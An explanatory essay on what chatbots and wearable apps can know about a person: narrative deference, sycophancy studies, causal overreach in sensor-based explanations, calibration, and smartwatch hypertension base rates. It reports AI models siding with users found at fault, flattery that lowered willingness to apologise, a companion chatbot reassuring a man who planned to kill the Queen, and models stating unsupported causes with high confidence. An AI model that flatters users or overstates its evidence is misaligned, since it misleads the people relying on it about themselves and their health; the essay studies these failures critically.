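When someone says "I'm angry with my sister", other people normally take their word for it. Philosophers call this special standing to describe one's own thoughts and feelings *first-person authority*. People have it partly because they usually have better evidence about their own minds than anyone else does. Another reason is that the words "I'm angry" can express the anger directly, as a shout does, without the speaker first gathering evidence about themselves.

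Despite this authority, people can be wrong about themselves. They can sincerely deny jealousy that is obvious to their friends. They are also less reliable about the causes of a feeling than about the feeling itself, so a man who knows he is irritable may blame his job when the cause is poor sleep. Someone who has seizures may depend on a partner to notice that one is coming. People are also often wrong about how they will feel after a move or a break-up.

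Other people and written records can correct a person's view of themselves. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, gives the example of a mood tracker that shows someone with depression that their earlier low periods passed within a few weeks. They may feel as though the depression will never end, and the tracker gives them evidence against that prediction without showing that they are wrong about how they feel now.

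The same distinction applies to the hypothetical app that told its user they were showing signs of burnout. The user has first-person authority over whether they felt flat, and no sensor reading could override that. Neither the user nor the app has the same authority over why the user felt flat.

### When a chatbot's story replaces a person's own

People work out much of what they think about their lives by talking to others. A friend's question can bring out a detail they had ignored, and a sister can laugh at the claim that they were a quiet child. In *Narrative deference*, the philosopher Eleanor Byrne (2024) uses the title term for a more one-sided relationship, in which a person gives someone else more authority than themselves over an experience central to their life story. Byrne explains that deferring to a doctor may help a person make sense of an overwhelming illness, and deferring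 to a partner may keep the peace with the person who provides care. But deference also makes the person's basic sense of who they are vulnerable.

Osler argues that people may defer to chatbots in this way. A chatbot replies with questions and interpretations, as a person would, but users tend to see it as an impartial machine with vast knowledge. They may therefore give its account of them more weight than a friend's. Pursuit's *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* warns that people readily absorb outside classifications of themselves, especially ones that seem authoritative.

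Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has just left her third job in a year and asks why she keeps doing this. It replies that she fears commitment because her parents divorced. She can treat this as an interpretation and test it against what she remembers. But if she starts to explain her life this way and forgets that one manager was a bully and another job was two hours away, she has deferred to the chatbot.

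Her story has also become neater and less accurate. *Masterplots*, story templates that recur throughout a culture, can make such an explanation persuasive because they are familiar. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* identifies their use as one of the ways chatbots affirm users and keep them engaged. A childhood wound that explains an adult's failures is one such plot, and it would fit many people who have left jobs.

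A partner or parent whom someone trusts to describe an event often witnessed it. Osler acknowledges that a chatbot can't supply memories of events as they can. It has the user's account, perhaps some stored conversations or data, and general patterns from its training. It can use these to suggest an interpretation, but they are a weak basis for treating it as an authority on somebody's past. Osler's argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how often people defer to chatbots. Osler also accepts that a chatbot may help a lonely person feel recognised or let someone talk about an experience they find too embarrassing to tell a friend.

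Osler also describes the opposite danger, in which a user has too much control over the story. By choosing what to disclose and repeating a preferred version, users can lead a chatbot to confirm almost anything. They can then mistake its agreement for a second opinion when it largely repeats their own. One man believed he was a trained assassin, and his companion chatbot had reassured him of his abilities. He was arrested in 2021 while trying to break into the Queen's residence at Windsor to kill her, and doctors later diagnosed psychosis.

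### Advice from someone who hears one side

Relationship questions involve at least two people's feelings, and a chatbot usually has only one person's account of them. The user is the authority on their own hurt, but not on what their partner meant. This makes personal advice particularly vulnerable to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions, whether taken or planned, 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was at fault, but the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.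 In one example, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Hearing only one side can't fully explain this result, because the Reddit readers had also seen only the writer's account and still found fault with the writer. Their verdict has the weaknesses of any majority opinion, although Cheng and colleagues obtained similar results using the judgments of paid online workers instead.

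They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such replies affect readers. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the participant's actions or to disapprove of them. Those it endorsed rated themselves 25% more "in the right", about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

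Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". In another experiment, telling people a reply came from an AI reduced their trust in it but not its effect on their judgment. A good rating from the user is therefore poor evidence that personal advice was good, just as a profit is poor evidence of a good investment decision. Training models on such ratings may make sycophancy worse.

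The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not whether those people later reconciled. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, are dated, so the 49% may not describe current chatbots. The findings about how people respond to endorsement depend less on which model was used.

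A chatbot that disagreed more would not necessarily give better advice. Osler describes *narrative gaslighting*, in which someone undermines a person's confidence in their own account of their life. A user whose partner is abusive may already doubt their memory, and a chatbot that urges them to see the partner's point of view could deepen that doubt. Another user may call their partner cruel after an argument the user started. The two users' first messages could look much alike, so it would be more useful for the chatbot to ask what each person said and did, and what the partner would say about it, before taking a side.

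## Explanations that claim more than the data show

A chatbot that has heard only one side of an argument can ask about the other. An app that explains a bad day from a phone's sensors often has even less information, and the user may not know the cause either. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what language models write in this situation. It uses the term *epistemic overreach* for an explanation that implies more than the available evidence can justify, such as the invented app's message, "You are showing signs of burnout".

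An explanation can overreach without being a *hallucination*, in which a model states something false or made up. If the app reported three hours of sleep on Tuesday when the phone had recorded six, that would be a hallucination, and the user could find the error by checking the record. The burnout message contradicts nothing in the record and may be true. It overreaches because three short nights, a low step count and the words "felt flat" are not enough to show that it is true.

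Overreach also differs from poor *calibration*, a mismatch between how confident a system's answers are and how often they are right. Suppose the app told every user, whatever their data, that they had a 10% chance of being burnt out, and one in ten of them was. The figure would be perfectly calibrated, but the app would still overreach if it presented the 10% as a finding from the user's own sleep and steps, because those data had no effect on the figure.

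### How the audit worked

Zhu and colleagues used data from three earlier studies of American college students, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience. Phones or wearable devices had recorded the students' activity and sleep, and the students had repeatedly reported their mood. The researchers selected 829 "anomalous" days from 432 students, when a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's own recent average. This threshold is low enough that about one in six days would meet it if a student's days followed a bell curve, so many of the selected days may have had no special cause.

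For each anomalous day, the researchers prepared three versions of the evidence, each covering that day and the two before it. The smallest included only activity, sleep and mood. The middle version added signs of social contact and phone use, such as calls, conversations and screen time. The largest also included context: students' own classes and deadlines in StudentLife, and locations and the university's term dates in the other two datasets.

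They then asked three small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, what might have contributed to the day. Each model received two kinds of prompt. The "open" prompt set no firm limits but included reminders to separate observations from interpretations and to flag weak evidence. The "bounded" prompt, an approach called *evidence-bounded prompting*, turned such reminders into rules. Under these rules, the model had to use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that it could not trace to the data, acknowledge gaps, and hedge when the evidence was weak. With 829 days, three versions of the evidence, two prompts and three models, the researchers collected 14,922 explanations.

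A larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each explanation against 16 yes-or-no items, each describing one form of overreach. The score is the share of items marked "yes":

overreach score = items marked "yes" / 16

The table applies the 16 items to the burnout message. A strict judge could reasonably mark nine of them.

| Dimension | Fits the burnout message | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
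| Cause | Names an unsupported cause; treats things that occurred together as cause and effect | Invents a mechanism |
| Missing context | Ignores relevant gaps; assumes circumstances that nobody recorded | Treats missing data as a sign that all was normal |
| Confidence | Overstates certainty; hedges too little; draws a broad conclusion from a few days | None |
| Time | None | Puts events in the wrong order; moves evidence to the wrong day; has a later event affect an earlier one; gives a cause and effect whose timing does not fit |
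| Diagnosis | Infers a condition; presents the day as a sign of a serious problem | Infers an unsupported psychological state (the user did report feeling flat) |

In *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), the World Health Organization (WHO) defines burnout as a result of chronic workplace stress, with three features: exhaustion, mental distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. "Felt flat" might reflect exhaustion, but the app has no information about the user's job, and three nights cannot show that anything is chronic. The message also makes burnout sound like a medical condition, but WHO does not classify it as one.

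Nine of the 16 items apply to the message, so it scores 0.56. Suppose the app had written a more careful one, "There is no record of how your days went, but three short nights may suggest stress at work." This version mentions the missing record and avoids certainty, but three items still apply because it names an unsupported cause, assumes something about work and infers a psychological state. It scores 3/16, or about 0.19.

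To check whether people could apply the items consistently, two of the researchers independently scored 100 explanations. They agreed on whether an explanation contained any overreach in 75% of cases, and on 86.3% of individual items. They would have agreed on 78% of items by chance if each had marked one item in eight, which is close to the judge's average, so the 86.3% is less impressive than it looks. The check also didn't compare the researchers with the judge, so the results depend heavily on how one model applied the items.

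### Correct descriptions, unsupported causes

Average scores across the three datasets ranged from 0.14 to 0.17 with open prompts, or slightly more than two items per explanation, and from 0.08 to 0.10 with bounded prompts. The table gives the open-prompt average first, then the bounded-prompt average.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
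| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three models | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

Bounded prompts worked best on GPT-5-nano, which had overreached most without them, and made little difference to Qwen. They raised the overreach score in a few combinations of model, dataset and evidence, mostly where it was already close to zero.

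The most common fault was naming causes that the data didn't support. With open prompts, the judge marked about 30% to 39% of the items on causes, depending on the dataset, 23% to 26% of those on confidence and 17% to 22% of those on diagnosis. It marked less than 4% of the items on missing context and almost none on time. The models usually described the days correctly and in the right order, then added a cause such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. One student had a mood score of 1 after scores of 3 and 2 on the previous two days. GPT-5-nano correctly noted the drop but then suggested reasons that the data didn't support, and the judge marked seven items.

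In another case, a GLOBEM entry recorded 25.67 hours of sleep for a student on a day flagged for poor sleep. GPT-5-nano described the value as unusual for that student and offered possible explanations for the poor sleep. A data error is a much more likely explanation than anything in the student's life.

Giving the models more data did not reliably help. In StudentLife, the average score with open prompts was 0.17 for all three versions of the evidence. Scores fell in the other two datasets as the evidence grew, but only because Llama and Qwen improved. GPT-5-nano's scores were worse (higher) with the most evidence than with the least in every dataset and with every prompt.

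Zhu and colleagues suggest that rich data make it easier to build a plausible story. If a student sleeps badly on Wednesday and the calendar shows an essay due on Thursday, stress about the essay seems the obvious cause. But the student may have finished the essay on Monday and been kept awake by a neighbour's party. The calendar shows a possible cause but no evidence that it was the actual one. This could also explain why StudentLife, the only dataset with students' own deadlines, had the highest average with open prompts, though the datasets differ in other ways.

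### Why hedging is not grounding

The bounded prompt told models to use phrases such as "may suggest" when evidence was weak. Zhu and colleagues point out that a claim can follow this rule and still overreach. If nothing in the record bears on stress, a model that writes "This may suggest stress" has introduced the idea itself. "This may suggest a new baby" would be just as cautious and would fit three short nights of sleep at least as well. A hedge lowers the confidence of a claim, but the claim is *grounded* only if the evidence gives some reason to make it rather than another.

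One student in the audit slept for nearly 14 hours and was barely active. Under the bounded prompt, Llama wrote that nobody could conclusively determine the reason for the low activity, but then offered interpretations. The judge marked five items, including an unsupported inference about the student's condition. A reader would probably remember the interpretations despite the correct disclaimer.

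It can be hard to tell whether a device's data reflect stress, even when the device displays a "stress" score. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared smartwatch readings with self-reports from 781 students in the Netherlands. For three months, the students wore a Garmin watch and answered short surveys four times a day. When a student's self-reported stress rose by one standard deviation, the watch's stress score rose by only 0.026 standard deviations on average. For many students, the score fell as self-reported stress rose.

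One reason is that watches infer stress mostly from the heartbeat. Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) explains that a person's heart can also beat faster from fear, excitement or sexual arousal. The watch may have measured the students' heartbeats accurately, but those measurements were weak evidence of how stressed the students felt. The corresponding figure for self-reported sleep quality and the length of sleep recorded by the watch was 0.26, ten times the figure for stress. Watch data therefore supports a comment about a poor night better than one about a stressful day.

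Hedges are also a weak warning of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models that weren't asked to hedge did so in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which left three-quarters of the wrong answers with no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader who relied on the wording alone would identify the right one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

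Some of the questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which person or thing they were about. Only 27 of the models' 471 answers to these questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first. For someone asking about their own life, "I am assuming you mean a normal working week" would be more useful than "possibly", because they could correct the assumption.

### Larger models and stricter methods

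The audit tested three small models that are far behind the best current ones. Llama's low scores may not reflect caution. In *WearableQA* (2026), a multiple-choice test about wearable data, the same Llama model chose the same one of ten answer positions in 51.5% of its direct answers. The correct answers were spread evenly, so an unbiased model would choose each position about 10% of the time. A model this limited may avoid unsupported stories partly because its explanations are less elaborate.

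Larger models can also claim too much, especially when people ask for practical advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) on six business scenarios. In each, two things occurred together, but the evidence could not show that one had caused the other. When prompted for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgment in 92% to 100% of cases. When asked for practical advice about the same statistics, they withheld one in only 7% to 18%. A short request to reconsider the causal relationships raised this to between 71% and 100%.

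These models could evidently recognise the problem, but usually didn't mention it when asked for advice. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, so the percentages may not apply to health. But a person who asks an app why they feel flat probably also wants help rather than academic scrutiny. Both prompts in the audit by Zhu and colleagues were likewise requests for possible contributors, which invite a model to name a cause even when the best answer is that the data do not reveal one.

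Instructions alone have failed to prevent overclaiming in similar tasks. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries with the original texts. Most of the ten models drew broader conclusions than the research supported, even when prompted for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse. Those models are now old, but developers still rely on such instructions. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), the prompt for an experimental health assistant includes instructions to "ground your responses in the provided data" and to provide "personalized, context-aware insights". When the data are thin, the second instruction makes the first harder to follow.

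Another approach restricts the evidence before the model writes anything. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 "evidence cards" prepared from clinical guidelines, research and other sources. Each card gives a fact or recommendation, the conditions under which it applies and the claims it must not support. The card on sleep length says that adults aged 18 to 64 need at least seven hours. It applies to people who repeatedly sleep clearly less than that, and a model must not use it to interpret a single short night.

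Their system first describes the pattern in someone's sleep record and selects the relevant cards. Software then retrieves the exact text of those cards, and the model uses it to write the guidance. For training examples, software checked the numbers against the sleep record. The same model that wrote the guidance then reviewed it in a fresh session. Without seeing which cards had been selected, it had to infer which ones the guidance used. The researchers kept only examples where its list matched the original selection exactly.

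Doctors and medical students compared the output with the sleep records in 30 cases. They gave the system 4.98 out of 5 for data accuracy and gave 4.08 to OpenAI's GPT Health, which had received the same records and all 22 cards in a single prompt. The raters came from the research team and did not score overreach separately, and the system had been trained for this format. The result still suggests that giving a model good evidence works better when its use of that evidence is also controlled.

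### When a guess is legitimate

Good doctors also go beyond the data in front of them. A doctor may tell a tired patient in January that it is probably a virus because many other patients have had one that week. Claude would have had to mark this as an unsupported cause, since its instructions ruled out outside knowledge, clinical assumptions and common sense. An explanation with a high score can therefore be reasonable, and even correct. "You were less active than usual" would score zero but tell most people nothing new. Nobody knows the true cause for most of these days, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether the data supported an explanation, not whether it was true or useful.

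Their strict rule makes sense for an audit, because a judge who could draw on common sense might excuse almost any familiar story. It is too strict for conversation. General knowledge can justify raising a possibility, as long as the listener can tell that the possibility comes from what is common among people and not from their own record. Tan and colleagues follow a similar principle by letting their system mention something absent from the record only as an explicit "if".

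The doctor's guess is also acceptable because it can be corrected. The doctor can ask about fever, examine the patient and order a blood test if the tiredness continues. A cautious answer could include a guess and still meet Okumura's similar standard. It had to admit that the evidence could not establish a cause, name the specific problem (such as another factor that could explain the result) and propose a way to find out more.

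The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026) reports that an early version of ChatGPT's health feature gave a columnist's heart health an F based on that data. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B, although OpenAI said it could not reproduce such wide swings. ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of how much oxygen his body could use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that these estimates can be too low by an average of 13%. His resting heart rate also appeared to change sharply whenever he bought a new watch, and ChatGPT treated this as a sign of his health.

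His doctor disagreed with the F and considered him at very low risk of a heart attack. The doctor then ordered a blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that ChatGPT had not suggested testing. ChatGPT and the doctor had both gone beyond what the watch could show, but the doctor followed up with a test that could prove the low-risk assessment wrong.

The burnout app could list the three short nights, the low step count and the diary note, explain that illness, a new baby or trouble at work can all lead to days like these, and ask whether any of them applies. If the user says they have dreaded going to work for months, burnout becomes a reasonable possibility to discuss with a doctor. If they say they have had a cold since Sunday, there is no reason to mention burnout.

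## What a stated confidence means for one person

When the burnout app asks about a cold or a new baby, the user's reply removes only some of the uncertainty. If the app then displayed "burnout: 70%", the user could tell from the number that some doubt remained, but not why it remained or whose chances the number described.

### Missing facts, chance and ignorance

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has had a headache for three days and asks whether it is serious. Some of the uncertainty comes from facts he knows but hasn't mentioned, such as whether the pain began suddenly or whether he hit his head, and the chatbot could ask about those. Some uncertainty would remain even if the chatbot had every fact a doctor could find out, because two people with the same history and test results can fare differently, and because "serious" has no exact meaning. The rest comes from the model itself,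 which may have learned the answer badly or not at all, even if it is in the medical literature.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar list of reasons why models cannot answer some questions: unavailable information, the limited abilities of small models, and ambiguities that need clarifying. Researchers often call uncertainty from chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty from ignorance *epistemic*. Missing context fits neither label well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate it to aleatoric uncertainty because the user's message doesn't reveal the missing context, but the user could often supply it in one sentence.

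A figure of 70% doesn't distinguish between these sources of doubt, although they call for different responses. If the doubt comes from a missing fact, the man should supply it. If it comes from the model's ignorance, he should look elsewhere, or the chatbot should search for better evidence. If it comes from chance, further questions won't help, and he has to decide what to do without knowing.

*The Curious Language Model* (2025) describes a system that estimates how much doubt a question would remove before asking it. For a possible question and reply, a language model marks which candidate diagnoses would still fit the reply, and the system bases its estimate on those marks. If four diagnoses are equally likely, a question that splits them two and two always leaves two. A question that separates one from the other three leaves one diagnosis a quarter of the time and three otherwise, an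 average of 2.5, so the first question is better.

### Calibration by hand

The usual measure of how far a system's stated confidence departs from its accuracy is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, write it in this form:

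ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is an invented chatbot's record on 100 health questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points | 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 0.50 × 15 = 7.5 |
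| All | 100 | 72 | 72% | | ECE = 11.5 points |

The chatbot is overconfident in every group, most of all in the one with the highest stated confidence. Its developers could correct this by displaying 55%, 70% and 80% instead. The ECE on these answers would fall to zero, but the top group would still contain ten wrong answers that look just like the forty right ones. Displaying 72% beside every answer would also bring the ECE to zero, but it wouldn't help users choose between answers.

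Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The chatbot in the table has an AUROC of 0.62, and correcting its stated confidences to 55%, 70% and 80% doesn't change it.

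### From a smartwatch notice to a person

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an Apple Watch feature that notifies people of possible hypertension, or high blood pressure. The watch's optical sensor records how blood vessels respond to heartbeats, not blood pressure itself, and software checks 30 days of this data for signs of hypertension.

Apple (2025) tested the feature on people with no earlier diagnosis of hypertension, who also measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff twice a day for 30 days. The average cuff reading was the reference standard. Of the 585 people with hypertension, 241 received a notice, a sensitivity of 41.2%. Of the 1,278 people without it, 1,179 received none. That share, 92.3%, is the feature's *specificity*.

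The chance that someone who receives a notice has hypertension depends on the base rate as well as on sensitivity and specificity. The table applies a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 92% to two groups of 1,000 people, with counts rounded to whole numbers.

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 300 | 50 |
| Correct notices | 123 | 21 |
| False notices | 56 | 76 |
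| Share of notices that are correct | 69% | 21% |
| People with hypertension but no notice | 177 | 29 |
| Share of people without a notice who have hypertension | 22% | 3% |

In the first group, most notices are correct. In the second, nearly four in five are false, even though the watch works just as well. The second group has so many healthy people (950) that the 8% of them who get false notices outnumber the people who get correct ones.

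The first column is close to the situation in the United States. Researchers applied Apple's results to national statistics and found that about 69% of people who get a notice have hypertension, and about 79% of those who don't get one do not have it, according to MedTech Dive.

The absence of a notice is weak evidence against hypertension in either group, because the feature misses 59% of people who have it. Apple accepted more missed cases to avoid false notices, and it tells users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will receive one.

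The same calculation is quicker with odds. AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, gives a *likelihood ratio* of 5.35 for a notice. This means that a notice is 5.35 times as likely in someone with hypertension as in someone without it (41.2% divided by 7.7%). Multiplying the odds before the notice by this ratio gives the odds after it:

1. A base rate of 14% means odds of 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163.
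2. After a notice, the odds are 0.163 × 5.35 = 0.87.
3. As a probability, that is 0.87 / 1.87 = 47%.

For silence the ratio is 0.64, so the absence of a notice reduces the odds by only about a third.

### Whose chances the number describes

The 14% in that calculation is the base rate among American adults under 30 who are unaware of having high blood pressure. University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) gives figures for several groups, from the same analysis that produced the national averages:

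| Group | Before any result | After a notice | Without a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

A person over 60 who has received no notice is more than twice as likely to have hypertension as the average person under 30. People who take the lack of a notice to mean they don't have hypertension will be wrong most often in the groups where it is most common.

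A Hispanic man of 65 who receives a notice belongs to two rows of the table. The row for his age puts his chance of hypertension at 81%, and the row for his ethnicity puts it at 63%. Both figures can be perfectly calibrated, since 81% of notices to older people and 63% of notices to Hispanic people could turn out to be correct. He either has hypertension or he doesn't, and each figure is the rate of hypertension among notice recipients in one of those groups, not a property of his own like his height.

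A figure for Hispanic men over 60 would fit him better, and one that also accounted for his weight and family history would fit better still. But each added detail leaves fewer people to estimate from, so a more personal figure is also less certain. Whoever builds an app that displays "81%" has to decide how many details to include, and the user doesn't see that decision.

The table's figures match a calculation that uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every group, but Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60 than in older people. The true chance for a 25-year-old with a notice may therefore differ from 47%. Apple also excluded 366 of the 2,229 people who enrolled, mostly because their watch or cuff data were insufficient, which could affect the estimates.

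Whether a hypertension notice counts as false depends on a conventional cut-off. Of the 99 people in Apple's study who received a false notice, 53 had blood pressure above normal but below the cut-off, which many doctors would want them to know.

The man of 65 can measure his blood pressure with a cuff for a week, which is better than choosing between 81% and 63%. His own readings would soon matter far more than either group's average. The group figure may still be the best people have for a prediction about the next ten years, or for a question like burnout that no instrument can settle.

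### Where a model's confidence comes from

Apple could test one fixed signal against one standard, but a chatbot answers questions on any subject, and its developers can attach a confidence to each answer in several ways.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The prompt requests a percentage or a score along with the answer | The number is more generated text, and may reflect how people usually write such numbers |
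| Token probabilities | Software reads the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer | One meaning can have many wordings, so the method suits "yes" or "no" better than a paragraph |
| Repeated answers | The model answers the same question perhaps 20 times, and the share that agree is the confidence | It costs more, and a model can repeat the same mistake |
| Conformal prediction | Software returns a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate | The rate is an average, and holds only if new cases resemble earlier ones |

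In conformal prediction, developers might take 500 past cases with known diagnoses and note what probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis in each. Suppose it was at least 8% in 450 of them. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 8%. If new patients resemble the past ones, about 90% of these lists will contain the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists.

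A list of six diagnoses shows more doubt than a list of one, but the 90% still describes a group. The lists could contain the correct diagnosis for nearly everyone with a common disease and for very few people with a rare one, and still do so for 90% of patients overall.

Models appear to have some usable signal of their own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared GPT-4o's measured confidence with its decisions to decline a question. The model declined more often when its confidence was lower, even when the prompt set no threshold, and confidence predicted refusals about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the difficulty of the question. GPT-4o is an old model, and its confidence could predict refusals but still be consistently too high.

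### Overconfidence on medical images

In a large test reported in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models questions about radiology images, such as which organ or abnormality they showed. Confidence, measured by agreement across 20 answers, exceeded accuracy in every model by 19 to 34 percentage points. The most accurate model, Qwen3-VL-32B, was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%. Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably better calibrated.

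Asking models to reason step by step barely improved their calibration, and most other ways of asking for a confidence did no better than a plain request. Du and colleagues warned four models that they would be punished for confident mistakes. On average across three datasets, the warning slightly reduced calibration error for one model and increased it for the other three. Their own method, which also challenged each answer and had a second model reassess the confidence, cut the error by about 40%.

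The evidence is mixed on whether training on medical material can harm calibration. Du and colleagues suspect it can, because a medical model had the highest calibration error of the four models, at 44%. But another medical model had the lowest, at 26%.

A simpler correction worked much better. Byun and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on some of the questions, fitted a curve that converts confidence into expected accuracy, and applied it to the remaining questions. For mid-sized models that stated their confidence in words, ECE on open-ended questions fell from 0.419 to 0.042. Like the invented chatbot's correction to 55%, 70% and 80%, this left the order of the answers unchanged, so a wrong answer given with high confidence still ranked above a correct answer given with low confidence.

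To change the order, they added a second signal that tested whether an answer depended on the image at all. If a model's answer barely changes when software distorts the X-ray, the model probably wasn't relying on it. Adding this signal improved AUROC by about 5 percentage points on average.

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) retrained two small models to state their confidence more accurately. They posed each training question in four versions, with the real image or a black one and with the original or altered answer options. They had each model answer every version ten times, then trained it to state the share it got right as its confidence. If a model did no better on a question with the real image than with the black one, it learned to state no more confidence with the real image.

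The results for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, show what this repaired:

| Test | Accuracy after retraining | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 81% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| Middle | 46% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| Hardest | 23% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

On the hardest test, the model was usually wrong, and training lowered its confidence accordingly. But its confidence still did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and no other method that Senoglu and colleagues tried did so either. On the easiest test, which resembled the training material, the model's calibration became slightly worse, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer benefits more from that separation than from better calibration.

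All these models are small by current standards, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the best chatbots. But the distinction matters for any model, because a developer who reports only a low calibration error may have corrected the model's average confidence without making individual answers any easier to judge.

### Lists of possibilities and new facts

Doctors often express uncertainty with a differential diagnosis instead of a percentage. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. The study gave 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, 29 published cases one stage at a time, from first symptoms to treatment. Given all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study.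 On questions about the differential, models often failed more than 80% of the time.

That second figure exaggerates the weakness. An answer failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones, so a list with four of the five correct diagnoses counted as a failure. The difference in average accuracy between final diagnoses and differentials was about 21 percentage points. Rao and colleagues also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and did not test any doctors, yet they conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, where doctors would keep several possibilities open.

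AI models did better in other tests. In a *Science* study of 143 difficult published cases, OpenAI's o1 included the correct diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time, epocrates reports. It consistently outperformed physicians across the study's tasks. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which concerned patients with acute poisoning, DeepSeek earned near-perfect marks for its lists of possible diagnoses, but doctors were better at the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the correct diagnosis in its list without putting it first.

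These results are compatible because the tests used different scoring criteria. A long list is more likely to contain the right answer, but also more likely to include something Rao and colleagues would have marked wrong. A list of twelve diseases that includes the right one may be of little use to a worried user if nothing shows which to take seriously.

A good differential diagnosis also changes as new facts arrive. Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 750 *script concordance* questions. Each question describes a case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a fact and asks how much that fact changes the likelihood. If a doctor suspects pneumonia, a clear chest X-ray should lower the probability, but the patient's eye colour should not change it. The score measures how closely the answers match those of an expert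 panel.

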